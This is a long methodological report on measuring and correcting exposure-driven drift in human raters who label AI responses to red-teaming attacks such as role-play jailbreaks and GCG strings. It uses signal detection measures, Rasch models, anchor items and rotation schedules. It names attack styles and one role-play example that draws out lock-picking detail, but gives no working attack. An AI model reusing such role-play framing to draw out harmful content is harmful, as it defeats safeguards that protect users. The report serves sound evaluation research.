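In the second row, hits and false alarms both fall and d′ stays the same, because raters have only become more willing to rate doubtful responses as harmless. In the third row, raters stop reading before the paragraph about the lock. They miss more harmful responses but clear no more harmless ones, so d′ falls and c rises. The headline figure is 50% in both rows, but raters in the second need a reminder of the standard, while those in the third need to read to the end.

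In the last row, sensitivity has nearly halved, but the share of harmful labels has dropped by only one point because the extra false alarms almost replace the lost hits. An experiment that counted only harmful labels would probably report no effect.

The comparison between groups applies to these measures too. If the group exposed to B finished with a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.28 on the same anchors, its c rose by 0.06. In the second row, where the criterion moved, c rose by 0.32, so about 0.25 of that rise is specific to role-play.

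With 59 raters per group, the standard error of a difference in d′ would be roughly 0.14, which is small enough to detect the falls in the table but probably not a fall of 0.2. Pooling raters can also create a false loss of sensitivity. If half the raters shifted c by 0.44 in one direction and half by 0.44 in the other, with no change in anyone's sensitivity, the d′ calculated from their combined labels would fall from 1.37 to 1.24. The analysis should therefore allow each rater a separate criterion, which the models in the next section can do.

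### Exact repeats or matched anchors

Repeating the same anchors guarantees that the second set is no easier than the first, but raters may remember their answers. If they recall and copy 30% of their earlier labels, a true fall of 10 points will look like a fall of 7. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the dialogue dataset that Markiewicz and colleagues studied, reports that the project removed access to earlier labels before showing the 30 texts again. This prevents raters from looking up their answers but not from remembering them. Zamaraeva and colleagues used a better method, giving their repeats new identifiers and hiding them among unfamiliar items. That may work less well for dialogues with distinctive scenarios, since a retired burglar advising his grandson is easier to remember than a sentence from a research paper.

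Matched anchors avoid this problem but may differ in ways that the pilot missed. To correct for this, half the raters in each group can judge set 1 first and the other half set 2 first. If set 2 gets 4 points fewer harmful labels, the rate of harmful labels will appear to fall by an extra 4 points in one half and rise by an extra 4 in the other, and the errors cancel. For role-play, matched anchors in alternating order with a few exact repeats seem the best choice. Exact repeats are less risky for attacks such as GCG, whose machine-generated strings of characters are hard to remember.

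### Raters who quit

Suppose 60 raters label an average of 60% of the anchors harmful, and then the 12 most severe raters, who average 76%, leave. The other 48 average 56%, so the group's rate falls by 4 points even though no rater's judgment has changed. Comparing each remaining rater with their own first round removes this error. It doesn't show how the raters who left would have changed, and they may have left because the material affected them most.

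Paying departing raters to judge the final anchors on their last day would help, if they are willing. Otherwise, the project should report how many people each group lost and how much the missing labels could change the result. If 10% of a group is missing and the rest label 50% of the anchors harmful, the full group's figure could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. That 10-point range is wider than the 8-point effect in the example, so even modest losses can leave the result in doubt.

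### Harder attacks and changed guidelines

Attackers learn and developers patch their models, so the attacks in week six may differ from those in week one. Fixed anchors keep this from distorting the measurement. If harmful labels fall by 15 points in ordinary work but by 5 on anchors, most of the 15-point fall probably comes from changes in the responses. The exposure may still change, for example if role-play becomes subtler while escalation stays the same. To prevent this, the project can collect all the attacks and responses before the test starts and draw each week's work from them at random.

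Guidelines and screens should also stay fixed. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which compared five layouts for labelling tweets, uses the phrase "researcher-induced concept drift" for changes in labels that come from how researchers set up the task. The researchers suspected that showing the hate-speech button first in a list had influenced the answers. In a single group, redesigning the form halfway through a project could change the labels in a way that looks like an exposure effect.

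If a rule has to change, both groups should switch on the same day, so that the change affects both sets of final labels. Some newcomers should also judge the anchors under the old rule and others under the new one. If the newcomers' rates are 60% under the old rule and 55% under the new one, about 5 points of a later fall among exposed raters probably come from the rule change. This correction may fail when the new rule concerns one style. For example, the role-play group would get 300 chances to practise applying a clause about fiction and the escalation group hardly any, so the groups may end up applying it differently.

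Automated labelling has the same problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers who label text with language models to keep a fixed set of items with known properties and rerun it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. This also works for human raters, but they can remember the items, so the project needs a reserve of matched replacements.

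### Using existing logs

Most projects can't assign raters at random for three weeks, and many have already finished. Researchers can still use these projects' logs to check whether labels changed with exposure, but showing that exposure caused the change is much harder.

The most useful comparison is between raters who judged the same responses in the same week but had read very different numbers of role-play attacks before, such as 400 and 40. As with the newcomers in the previous section, a gap between the two groups could still come from other differences between the raters. Managers may assign role-play attacks to people who tolerate them well, and the raters who have read 400 are those who did not quit.

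Labels from the first week are a check on this, because attacks that a rater read later can't have affected them. If the raters who went on to read 400 attacks were already more lenient by the same amount in their first week, exposure is not needed to explain the gap.

Some queues happen to assign responses almost at random. If the software gives each available rater the next response from a shuffled pool, one rater may see 180 role-play attacks in a month and another 140. This difference has little to do with the raters' judgment, so it allows a fairer comparison between them. But the difference is small, so researchers could learn much from it only in a large project.

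If the log contains reference labels, it can show how accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) does this with a public log in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 small photographs of known objects. One person improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. That person passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose this person and two others because their accuracy changed in clear patterns, so the examples do not show how common drift is. Average accuracy was 94.9%, or about ten mistakes per person, and among thousands of people some will make most of their mistakes close together by chance. Still, the example suggests that attention checks can miss a real decline.

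Logs can also show whether one label affects the next. Mathur and colleagues fitted this equation to several datasets, using a logistic version for yes-or-no labels:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × reference label + noise

If raters judge every item on its merits, β₁ should be zero. For judgments about which of two events came first, β₁ was −0.51 after the researchers excluded people who gave every item the same answer, so the odds of answering "true" were about 40% lower just after another "true". For translations, β₁ was positive. Among careful workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence task to 0.015 in the last third, so some sequence effects may fade with practice.

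Adding two counts to the equation makes it a test for an exposure effect. The first is the number of earlier items the rater has judged in the same attack style, and the second is the total number judged. If labels change with the first count after allowing for the second, the change is specific to the style. The two counts must vary separately. If a rater has judged only role-play, the counts are identical and no analysis can separate their effects.

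A simpler check is to compare the ratings that closely follow a striking item with the other ratings. Zamaraeva and colleagues had six examples in which the phrase "rather than" introduced an alternative that no author would defend. They tested whether seeing one made raters more likely to find any of the next five uses annoying. It did not. A1 found 9% of uses annoying afterwards and 11% otherwise, and A2 found 5% and 9%. Six examples are too few to settle the question, but a red-teaming log might contain hundreds of flagrantly harmful responses that could be used in the same way.

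Agreement between annotators can fall over time for reasons other than repeated exposure. In the Setswana sentiment project, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the students' labelling speed had levelled off before the largest drop in their agreement, so a faster pace is an unlikely explanation. The university calendar showed that assignments were due at the time. Without it, the number of tweets already labelled would have looked like the obvious cause.

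Even a perfect log leaves one problem that more data can't solve. For every label:

current week = starting week + weeks worked

Suppose raters become 1 point more lenient with each week of work. The labels would look the same if everyone became 1 point more lenient with each calendar week, perhaps because the attacks were changing, and each new weekly cohort started 1 point more severe than the last. If raters work at a steady pace, their exposure rises in step with weeks worked, so the log fits both explanations equally well. Repeating anchors rules out changes in the responses as the cause, and giving new cohorts the same anchors in their first week shows whether they started more severe.

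Comparing one rater's labels for two styles in the same week removes some of this ambiguity, because the rater's general severity and the date are the same for both. If labels fall only for the style that the rater has been reading, fatigue is an unlikely explanation. But attackers may have been refining that style, so the responses it elicits may also have changed. Without anchors or reference labels, the log can't show whether the rater's standard or the material changed.

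## Estimating and correcting the bias with statistical rater models

A raw attack success rate depends partly on which raters judged which attacks. If the most severe raters got the role-play attacks, role-play will look more dangerous than it is. A statistical rater model uses all the labels to estimate both how harmful each response is and how severe each rater is, and it can include a term for how often the rater has already seen an attack style. Researchers have used these models on essays, news summaries and hate speech, so it is an inference that they would also work for attacks on AI models.

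Without anchors, reference labels or unexposed raters, the software will still give an estimate of the exposure effect, but that estimate will come from a modeling assumption.

### One scale for responses and raters

The many-facet Rasch model is the most widely used of these models. John Michael Linacre set it out in 1989, extending Georg Rasch's model of test-takers and questions. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction for language examiners, defines a facet as anything in the testing situation that affects scores systematically, such as the rater, the task or the scoring criterion. The model places all the facets on one scale, measured in log-odds:

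log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance is 0 on the log-odds scale, 60% is 0.41 and 90% is 2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together cannot produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. A fixed change in log-odds shifts the rate most near 50%. A fall of 0.33 lowers a rate of 60% to 52%, but a rate of 90% only to 87%.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give the model in a form that suits ratings of quality:

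log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

Pₖ is the chance that rater j gives output n a score of k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the score just below. θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. Severity has a minus sign because a harsh rater gives lower scores for the same quality. The threshold τ is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Each rater has separate thresholds, which can be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

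For harm labels the sign of severity changes, because a severe rater calls more responses harmful. With a single yes-or-no question, the criterion and the thresholds also drop out. Adding exposure gives:

log(P / (1 − P)) = hₙ + sⱼ + γ × xⱼₙ + λ × tⱼₙ

- P is the chance that rater j calls response n harmful.
- h is the harmfulness of the response.
- s is the rater's severity at the start of the project.
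- x is the rater's exposure, in hundreds of earlier items with the same attack style, and γ is the effect of each hundred.
- t is the total number of earlier items in hundreds, whatever their style, and λ is the general drift that comes with them.

If γ is −0.11 for role-play and λ is zero, a rater who had a 60% chance of calling a response harmful at the start would have a 52% chance after 300 role-play attacks. If γ differs between styles, each style should have a separate γ. A straight line is the simplest choice, but a curve would fit better if the effect levels off early, as it may have for one of the "rather than" raters.

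A single exposure term, γ, measures a shift in a rater's criterion well but can entirely miss a loss of sensitivity. The hit rates of the two invented raters both fell from 0.84 to 0.69. For the rater who became lenient, the log-odds of judging a response harmful changed by −0.86 on harmful responses and −0.93 on harmless ones, so one value of γ describes both changes. For the rater who became careless, the log-odds changed by −0.86 on harmful responses and +0.86 on harmless ones. If half the responses are harmful, these changes cancel and γ comes out near zero. Estimating γ separately for harmful and harmless anchors solves this problem.

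### Severity that changes step by step

Raters may also drift in ways that don't follow their exposure. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets each rater's severity take a small random step every day:

severity on day 1 ~ Normal(0, 1)

severity on day t ~ Normal(severity on day t − 1, σ)

The second line centres today's severity on yesterday's, with σ as the typical size of the change. Each rater has a separate σ, which is small for steady raters and large for erratic ones. The model is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which describes which values are plausible before the data are used. The most important prior here is the one on σ, which describes how common strong drift is likely to be.

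Uto tested the model on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters each marked a quarter of the essays per day for four days, on a five-category scale and in a separate random order. Five more raters followed instructions to mark badly. On a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of 1, the severity of the rater told to become more severe rose from −1.19 to 0.32, and the severity of the rater told to become more lenient fell from 0.73 to −0.03. The ordinary raters mostly held steady, though one drifted from 0.44 to 0.05. Their average severity was −0.29 on the first day and −0.31 on the last, so there was almost no shared drift.

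Linking each day to the one before improved the model's fit to the essay scores. In simulations, it reduced the typical error in estimates of a rater's daily severity from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater marked every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters marked each essay. Uto generated the simulated scores from the same model, which gives that model an advantage. The remaining error is also large for red-teaming. Uto's equation multiplies severity by 1.7, so an error of 0.28 is nearly 0.5 log-odds, more than the fall from 60% to 52%. Two labels per response would not be enough to track one rater from day to day, although an average over many raters would be more precise.

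The prior also has more influence when data are sparse. With two or three raters per essay, a prior favoring little drift shrank the estimates of real changes, while a looser prior made steady raters look unstable.

Uto's model describes how severity moved without explaining why. A natural extension, though an untested one, would add exposure to each step:

severity in week t ~ Normal(severity in week t − 1 + γ × new exposure, σ)

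Here γ captures the change that goes with reading more of one attack style, and σ covers everything else that makes a rater drift.

### How much adjustment can change

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the quality-rating form to data OpenAI had collected on news summaries. Fifteen raters produced 6,312 ratings of 639 summaries, scoring coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, language models and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

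T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries of the same kind of news. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook every other source, including the people. One of these two had received many of its ratings from severe raters, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale.

The new ranking is not necessarily right, because there was no independent measure of quality to check it against and many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate one that included the source as a facet. Comparing the sources therefore assumes that the separate fits share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives evaluation teams a reason to check whether adjustment changes their own rankings, without showing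 that the adjusted rankings can be trusted automatically.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had a firmer basis for comparison, a set of 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. They answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A model fitted to their answers fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question. Nine language models then answered the same questions about 70 of the most heavily labelled comments, and the paper estimated how severe each one was on the human scale.

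All nine language models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. (Sachdeva and Boudol define severity the other way round, as reluctance to flag, so their figures for the nine are negative.) This shared difference became visible only when the researchers held the human scale fixed. On a larger set of comments, a scale built only from the models' labels put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. Similarly, if everyone on a panel has read the same three hundred role-play attacks, their labels alone would not reveal a shift in severity that they all share.

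Sachdeva and Boudol also added terms that let severity vary with context. Of 126 combinations of a language model and a group targeted by the comments, 82 needed a statistically significant adjustment. An exposure term works the same way, with the number of earlier attacks in place of the targeted group. They also found that reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments. In the largest case, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by a factor of 1.84, enough to turn a 50% chance into 35%. These results are evidence that the method can detect context effects in language models, but they don't show whether people get used to an attack style.

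### Why a shared shift looks like milder responses

Suppose a panel judges new role-play responses every week. Every rater calls 60% of them harmful in week one and 52% in week four. In log-odds, this is a drop of 0.33, from 0.41 to 0.08. If we assume for simplicity that all the responses within a week are equally harmful, each row of the table explains the week-four labels equally well.

| Explanation | Harmfulness in week four | Severity in week four | Sum |
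|---|---|---|---|
| The responses became milder | 0.41 − 0.33 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The raters became more lenient | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Some of each | 0.41 − 0.13 = 0.28 | −0.20 | 0.08 |

The same is true for any constant c:

(h + c) + (s − c) = h + s

Only the sum affects the labels, so no number of labels can determine c, and the software must set it by convention. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2020) uses a common convention, which fixes the raters' average severity at zero. A shift shared by all raters then cannot appear as a change in severity, so the model assigns all 0.33 to the responses, and the developer concludes that role-play has become less effective.

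The exposure term alone isn't enough to separate rater bias from a real change in harmfulness. If everyone who judges a week-four response has already read the same three hundred attacks, an exposure effect of −0.33 and a 0.33 drop in harmfulness predict identical labels. A Bayesian model will split the drop in ratings between the two, but its priors will determine the split.

Anchor items can separate a change in the raters from a change in the responses. As Linacre explains in *Noncenter facet = 1*, part of the manual for the Facets software, fixing the value of any element sets the zero point for its facet. If the rate on matched anchors falls from 60% to 57%, the raters account for about 0.12 logits of the overall drop and milder responses for the other 0.2.

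Ratings from comparable newcomers can also be used to estimate the exposure effect. If newcomers call 60% of the week-four responses harmful and the exposed panel calls 52% of them harmful, the estimated effect is a drop of 0.33 in the log-odds of a harmful rating.

Exam organisations face this problem whenever they reuse a question, because the people marking it may have changed their standard. They usually use trend scoring, which means rescoring a set of earlier answers at the later date (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) tested how much this rescoring matters on a licensing exam for teachers. Written answers supplied only 30% of the marks, yet using them to link two sittings without rescoring produced large errors. Linking through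 the multiple-choice questions alone, which no human marks, still left an error of more than half a point.

To apply trend scoring to red-teaming, a team would mix week-one responses into the week-four queue, preferably giving each rater responses that only colleagues had judged before. The multiple-choice result is a reason for caution about the easier option of using an unchanging automated judge as the fixed point. Repeated exposure to burglar stories will not affect the judge, but its errors may change as attackers write different stories.

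A project that has collected all its responses in advance can avoid most of the problem by shuffling them separately for each rater. In Uto's experiment, one rater might mark an essay on the first day and another might mark it on the fourth. If all ten raters had grown more lenient together, the same essays would have received higher marks late in the week than early. The average stayed flat, which is evidence against a shared drift in that group.

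### What overlap the data must have

A rater model can compare two raters only if a chain of shared items connects them. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a page of the Facets manual, gives an example in which raters 1 and 2 mark three examinees while raters 3 and 4 mark four others. The software warns of two "disjoint subsets". If the second pair gives lower marks, the data can't show whether those raters were harsher or their examinees were worse.

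When the concern is exposure, the software may not show such a warning. A standard model assumes that each rater's severity stays constant, so a rater who worked in both week one and week four counts as a link between them. The software then reports the data as connected, even though the link depends on the assumption the project wants to test. A useful check is to treat each rater in each week as a separate rater. If weeks one and four are then disconnected, only the assumption of constant severity was connecting them.

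Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough overlap that no group of raters works on a separate set of items. Every rater doesn't need to score every output. In Li and colleagues' simulation of ten raters and 500 test-takers, the average error in the model's estimates rose only from 0.16 to 0.23 when each test-taker had three raters instead of ten. However, those raters scored each test-taker on ten items. A yes-or-no harm label gives much less information about a response, so a red-teaming project would need more overlap to reach the same precision.

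The overlap must also include responses rated by both heavily exposed raters and newcomers. As in the analysis of existing logs, raters need to work on more than one style, or the model can't separate γ from λ.

### Objections to this kind of model

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks, with 192 language models as the test-takers, and rejected it on all eight. Their result concerns prompts rather than raters. For raters, the equivalent assumption is that all of them are equally good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, which is unlikely in a panel that mixes specialists with newcomers. Li and colleagues describe models that give each rater a separate sensitivity, but these models require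 estimating more parameters.

Extra flexibility can make the results unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and picked the 25 sharpest items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader doubt about item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. It compares four ways of fitting these models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on AI benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. *An Interpretable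 and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one popular software package recovered known values poorly, and that some patterns of missing data made the calculations less stable.

None of these simulations involved human raters, but red-teaming data have similar weaknesses. Most projects have few raters and many missing combinations of rater and response. Harmfulness is also unlikely to follow a bell curve when 992 of 1,040 attacks fail, as they did in Wan and colleagues' data. An evaluation team should therefore simulate labels using its own schedule and a known exposure effect, and check that the model recovers that effect before trusting its estimates from real labels.

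Like the Dawid–Skene model, the Rasch model assumes independence. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, it treats each rater as an independent expert, so errors shared by the whole panel will make its margin of error too narrow.

### Which diagnostics to read

Many standard diagnostics have the same weakness as a leave-one-rater-out analysis, because they only compare raters with each other. *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course*, for example, reports a separation index, which counts distinct levels of severity, and a test of whether all raters are equally severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile. None of these results would change if every rater shifted by 0.33.

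Agreement is also a poor check on the scale itself. The nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well about whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), but their thresholds were out of order, which suggests that the five answers did not form five successive steps.

| Check | What a bad result means | Use against a shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of a Bayesian model (Uto looked for an R-hat below 1.1 and an effective sample size above 400) | The calculation has not settled | None |
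| Separation index and test of equal severity | Raters differ from each other | None |
| Order of the thresholds | Raters do not use the scale as intended | None |
| Refitting with other priors and exposure curves | Assumptions are driving the answer | Warns that the data cannot settle the question |
| Simulation with a known exposure effect | The schedule cannot measure the effect | Shows whether the project could detect a shift |
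| Predicting anchors left out of the fit | The exposure term is wrong | Tests the correction directly |

### When to report a range

To turn the estimates back into an attack success rate, the project calculates the chance that a rater of average starting severity and no exposure would call each response harmful, then averages these chances:

corrected rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(h + average s))

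This correction estimates what the panel would have reported without the exposure, which may still differ from the true rate. In the earlier invented comparison, role-play and escalation both had a true success rate of 20%, but the rater reported 19% for the familiar role-play and 30% for the unfamiliar escalation. Removing the exposure effect would raise role-play to 30%, which correctly ties the two styles but moves the role-play figure further from 20%. Correcting the rates themselves as well as the comparison requires hit and false-alarm rates measured against reference labels.

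Reporting a single corrected rate is reasonable if anchors or comparable unexposed raters identify the shift, the model predicts the left-out anchors, and the answer hardly changes under other sensible priors. The raw rate should still appear beside it. Otherwise, it is more honest to report a range, which can be wide. With 400 independent anchor labels before exposure and 400 after, a fall from 60% to 52% has a standard error of about 0.14 log-odds. If the panel also reports 52% on its ordinary work, the corrected rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 53% to about two-thirds, before allowing for uncertainty in the 52% itself.

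Without anchors or unexposed raters, the project can't estimate the shift and can only show what different assumptions about it would imply. If a shift of up to 0.33 in either direction seems plausible, a reported rate of 52% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 44% to 60%. These limits come from a judgment about plausible shifts, so the range is not a confidence interval. If escalation has a well-measured rate of 55%, the project can't tell which of the two styles works better.

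## Reducing the bias through scheduling, turnover and calibration

A manager can limit exposure before labelling starts by choosing who judges which responses, and in what order. Replacing and retraining raters comes later, costs more and can introduce new errors. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these remedies reduces an exposure effect in attack judging. Most of the evidence comes from exam scoring, where organisations have long had to hold many raters to one standard, so applying it to attacks is an inference except where the text names a red-teaming project.

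### Mix the attack styles

Suppose twelve raters each judge 300 responses a week, and the panel's responses are split equally among four attack styles. If each rater specialises in one style, each has judged 1,200 responses to that style after four weeks. If each rater judges all four styles, that number falls to 300 per style, though the panel does the same amount of work. Mixing styles also breaks up the runs of similar responses that can produce contrast effects.

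For the red-teaming method STAR, Weidinger and colleagues used software to write each attacker's instructions, varying the rule to break, the use case, the demographic group to target and how adversarial to be. They wanted attacks to cover the target area evenly, but a project could vary the attack style in the same way so that raters receive a mix. They kept to five parameters because people can only keep track of so many, and warned that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such instructions. Mixing could also make it harder for raters to use what they have learned, since a rater who knows where to find the hidden instructions in role-play attacks would keep switching to attacks with instructions hidden elsewhere.

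The share of harmful responses also matters, because people may widen a category as its members become rarer or narrow it as they become more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch for this reason, although they mainly wanted to study newer ones. After a patch, a red-teaming project could add harmful responses from an earlier model and exclude them when calculating the attack success rate. This adds work and exposes raters to more harmful material.

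### Shuffle the order for each rater

Each rater should get the items in a separate random order, which takes almost no effort. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a study of meeting summaries, did this but also let people return to earlier samples. When judging attacks, a rater who returns to an earlier response applies a newer standard to it, so the software should lock each label or log every change.

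Random order protects comparisons because it spreads drift evenly over the styles:

reported rate for a style = rate under the starting standard + average shift when its items were judged

A rater might become 1 percentage point more lenient with every 100 items. If this rater judges 300 role-play attacks and then 300 escalation attacks, the measured success rate drops by an average of 1.5 points for role-play and 4.5 points for escalation. Role-play then looks 3 points more effective relative to escalation than it is. If the same 600 items arrive in random order, both rates drop by an average of 3 points. This makes the comparison fair, but both rates are still too low, and shuffling can't reveal that error.

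Shuffling offers less protection if a rater's judgment shifts for only one style. A rater who grows lenient only towards role-play attacks will still understate their success rate relative to escalation. The same problem arises if role-play makes up most of the queue, because exposure to it then builds up faster.

The same treatment helps when comparing model releases. A project can put responses from both releases in one queue and hide which release each came from. If the old release's responses have already been rated, the project can put a random sample of them back in the queue.

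*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) describes how the testing organisation ETS scores written and spoken exam answers. It recommends assigning answers to raters at random and telling raters as little as possible about the test taker. It also suggests limiting how many answers from one test taker go to the same rater, because the first score can influence the next. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to limit how many responses to the same attacker or template a rater judges.

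### Cap exposure

A cap on items per sitting deals with fatigue. In the photograph-labelling log used in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, one of the three people the researchers picked out labelled about 120 images almost perfectly, and then their accuracy fell sharply. A break after 100 images might have helped.

A cap on the total number of attacks of one style that each rater sees targets the exposure effect itself, but nobody knows where to set it. If raters of attacks settle into a new standard within 200 items, as one of the "rather than" raters may have done, a cap of 600 leaves them biased for the last 400. If their standard shifts steadily instead, the same cap prevents the largest shifts. An experiment is needed to show which pattern is closer to the truth.

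It is also unclear whether the effect fades during a break. A rater who reaches the cap and comes back a month later may have kept the shifted standard, so a project should check returning raters on anchor items first. If everyone judges all four styles equally often, they reach the cap on all of them at about the same time and can't move to another style, so the project needs new raters.

### Replace raters gradually

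New raters have seen few attacks, but they have less practice and may miss the useful paragraph in a long story. Hiring more of them can lower standards. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* describes an analysis by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, of a system in which two people mark each exam and a third marks it only if the first two scores differ widely. Ofqual expected this to require at least 2.5 times as many markers and thought it could "dilute" their quality. Extra markers did not always improve accuracy, and on one 16-mark business studies question, using two markers reduced the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points.

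Replacing all raters at once can make a change in raters look like a change in the model. If an exposed panel reports a 22% success rate for one release and an entirely new panel reports 30% for the next, the developer will think the model has become less safe, even though the true rate may have been 30% both times. When cohorts overlap, some raters judge both releases, and newcomers judge the same responses as experienced colleagues.

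The schedule below is for twelve raters and four attack styles. Each rater judges 300 items a week, about 75 of each style, and so reaches the cap of 600 items per style after eight weeks. Every two weeks, three raters leave and three new ones replace them. Because the original twelve all start together, the first three groups have to leave before they reach the cap.

| Weeks | Exposure per style at the start, by group of three raters | Average for the panel | Average if nobody is replaced |
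|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 150, 150, 150, 0 | 113 | 150 |
| 5–6 | 300, 300, 150, 0 | 188 | 300 |
| 7–8 | 450, 300, 150, 0 | 225 | 450 |
| 9–10 | 450, 300, 150, 0 | 225 | 600 |

From week 7, the panel has the same mixture of new and experienced raters at the start of every fortnight. If each hundred attacks made raters 2 points more lenient, the panel would start each fortnight 4.5 points below its original standard. A panel with no replacements would be 12 points below by week 9 and still falling. Staggered replacement therefore leaves some bias but keeps it roughly constant. It largely cancels out in comparisons between releases judged after week 6, but comparisons with the first six weeks are less reliable.

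If each rater judges an exactly even mixture of styles, role-play is always a quarter of their total exposure, so a statistical model can't separate the effect of role-play from general drift. To avoid this, each rater can judge 120 items of one style and 60 of each of the others every week, and switch to a different main style every fortnight. After eight weeks, the rater has still judged 600 items of each style. If three raters have each style as their main one at any time, the panel still judges 900 items of every style per week.

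Anchors make up 5% of the work, or 15 per rater each week. With the uneven mixture, each rater gets six anchors in their main style and three in each of the others. A rater needs 120 different anchors over eight weeks, so a bank of 30 per style is enough to avoid repeats. All raters can use the same bank, each in a separate random order.

The panel produces 45 anchor labels per style each week. If raters call about 60% of the anchors harmful, the standard error is about 7 points for one week and just under 4 for four weeks, even if the labels are independent. A weekly dip in one style is therefore weak evidence of drift. Comparing the raters who are about to leave with those who have just arrived is more useful, because the schedule produces a new comparison every two weeks, with 90 anchor labels from each group. After four handovers, the standard error of the difference across all styles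 is about 3.7 points, just small enough to detect an 8-point gap. The gap could reflect practice as well as exposure, so the project should also compare the two groups' hits and false alarms.

The main cost is hiring, because this schedule requires 78 new raters a year. If each rater trains for two days and then works for forty, training adds 5% to paid time. A cap of 300 would double the number of hires. In a specialised field such as biological weapons, there may not be enough qualified people for either schedule, and a project would have to rely more on anchors and correction.

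In one of the ETS case studies, scoring leaders normally reviewed the whole panel once a month, but did so more often when many new raters joined. A panel that replaces a quarter of its members every fortnight should probably stay on the more frequent schedule permanently. The case studies also suggest that 5% anchors may be too few. ETS used about 5% pre-scored answers for an experienced, stable panel, but 10% for raters who worked only once a year.

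### Train and check raters on each style

In exam scoring, raters usually have to pass a calibration test on answers with known scores before they start. McCaffrey and colleagues also recommend retraining after a long gap or a run of poor scores. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* (2019) describes calibration as a way to control drift. The training examples should include unusual answers. For role-play, these might be a burglar's story with one usable paragraph, a similar story with none, and a refusal given in character.

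Raters should qualify separately for each attack style. Examiners at WJEC, a Welsh exam board, mark eight pre-marked answers, called seeds, for each question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. An examiner who does badly on one question stops marking it until they have discussed the problem with a senior colleague, but may continue marking other questions. Similarly, a rater could be ready to judge role-play attacks but not yet escalation attacks.

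Eight items give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. If the pass mark were seven, a rater with 80% accuracy would pass about half the time, and one with 95% accuracy would fail about 6% of the time. The test can catch serious misunderstandings but will usually miss a small shift in a rater's standard.

Once raters are working, the checks should be hard to spot. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a UK government guide, explains that exam boards mix seeds into the real marking at random without telling the examiner. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having raters relabel a small fixed set from their training at the start of each batch. This takes little effort and could give early warning, but raters would know they were being checked and might remember their answers.

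Even hidden anchors can stand out if harmful responses are rare. Among a rater's 285 ordinary items, a 5% attack success rate produces about 14 harmful responses. If nine of the 15 anchors are harmful, nearly 40% of the harmful responses the rater sees are anchors. Adding some harmful responses whose ratings nobody checks would make the anchors harder to recognise.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also suggest a warning when a rater's runs of identical labels average more than 1.8 items. That threshold would be useless for yes-or-no labels, because an attentive rater's runs would average 2 even if half the responses were harmful, and about 10.5 if only 5% were.

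Exam organisations try to tell raters about their mistakes quickly. When harmful responses are rare, this could backfire in attack judging, because experiments suggest that feedback makes people reluctant to report them. A safer approach might be to give feedback on a separate practice set, where half the responses are harmful, and explain each answer. Raters should not hear the project's current attack success rate. Nobody has tested this combination on attacks.

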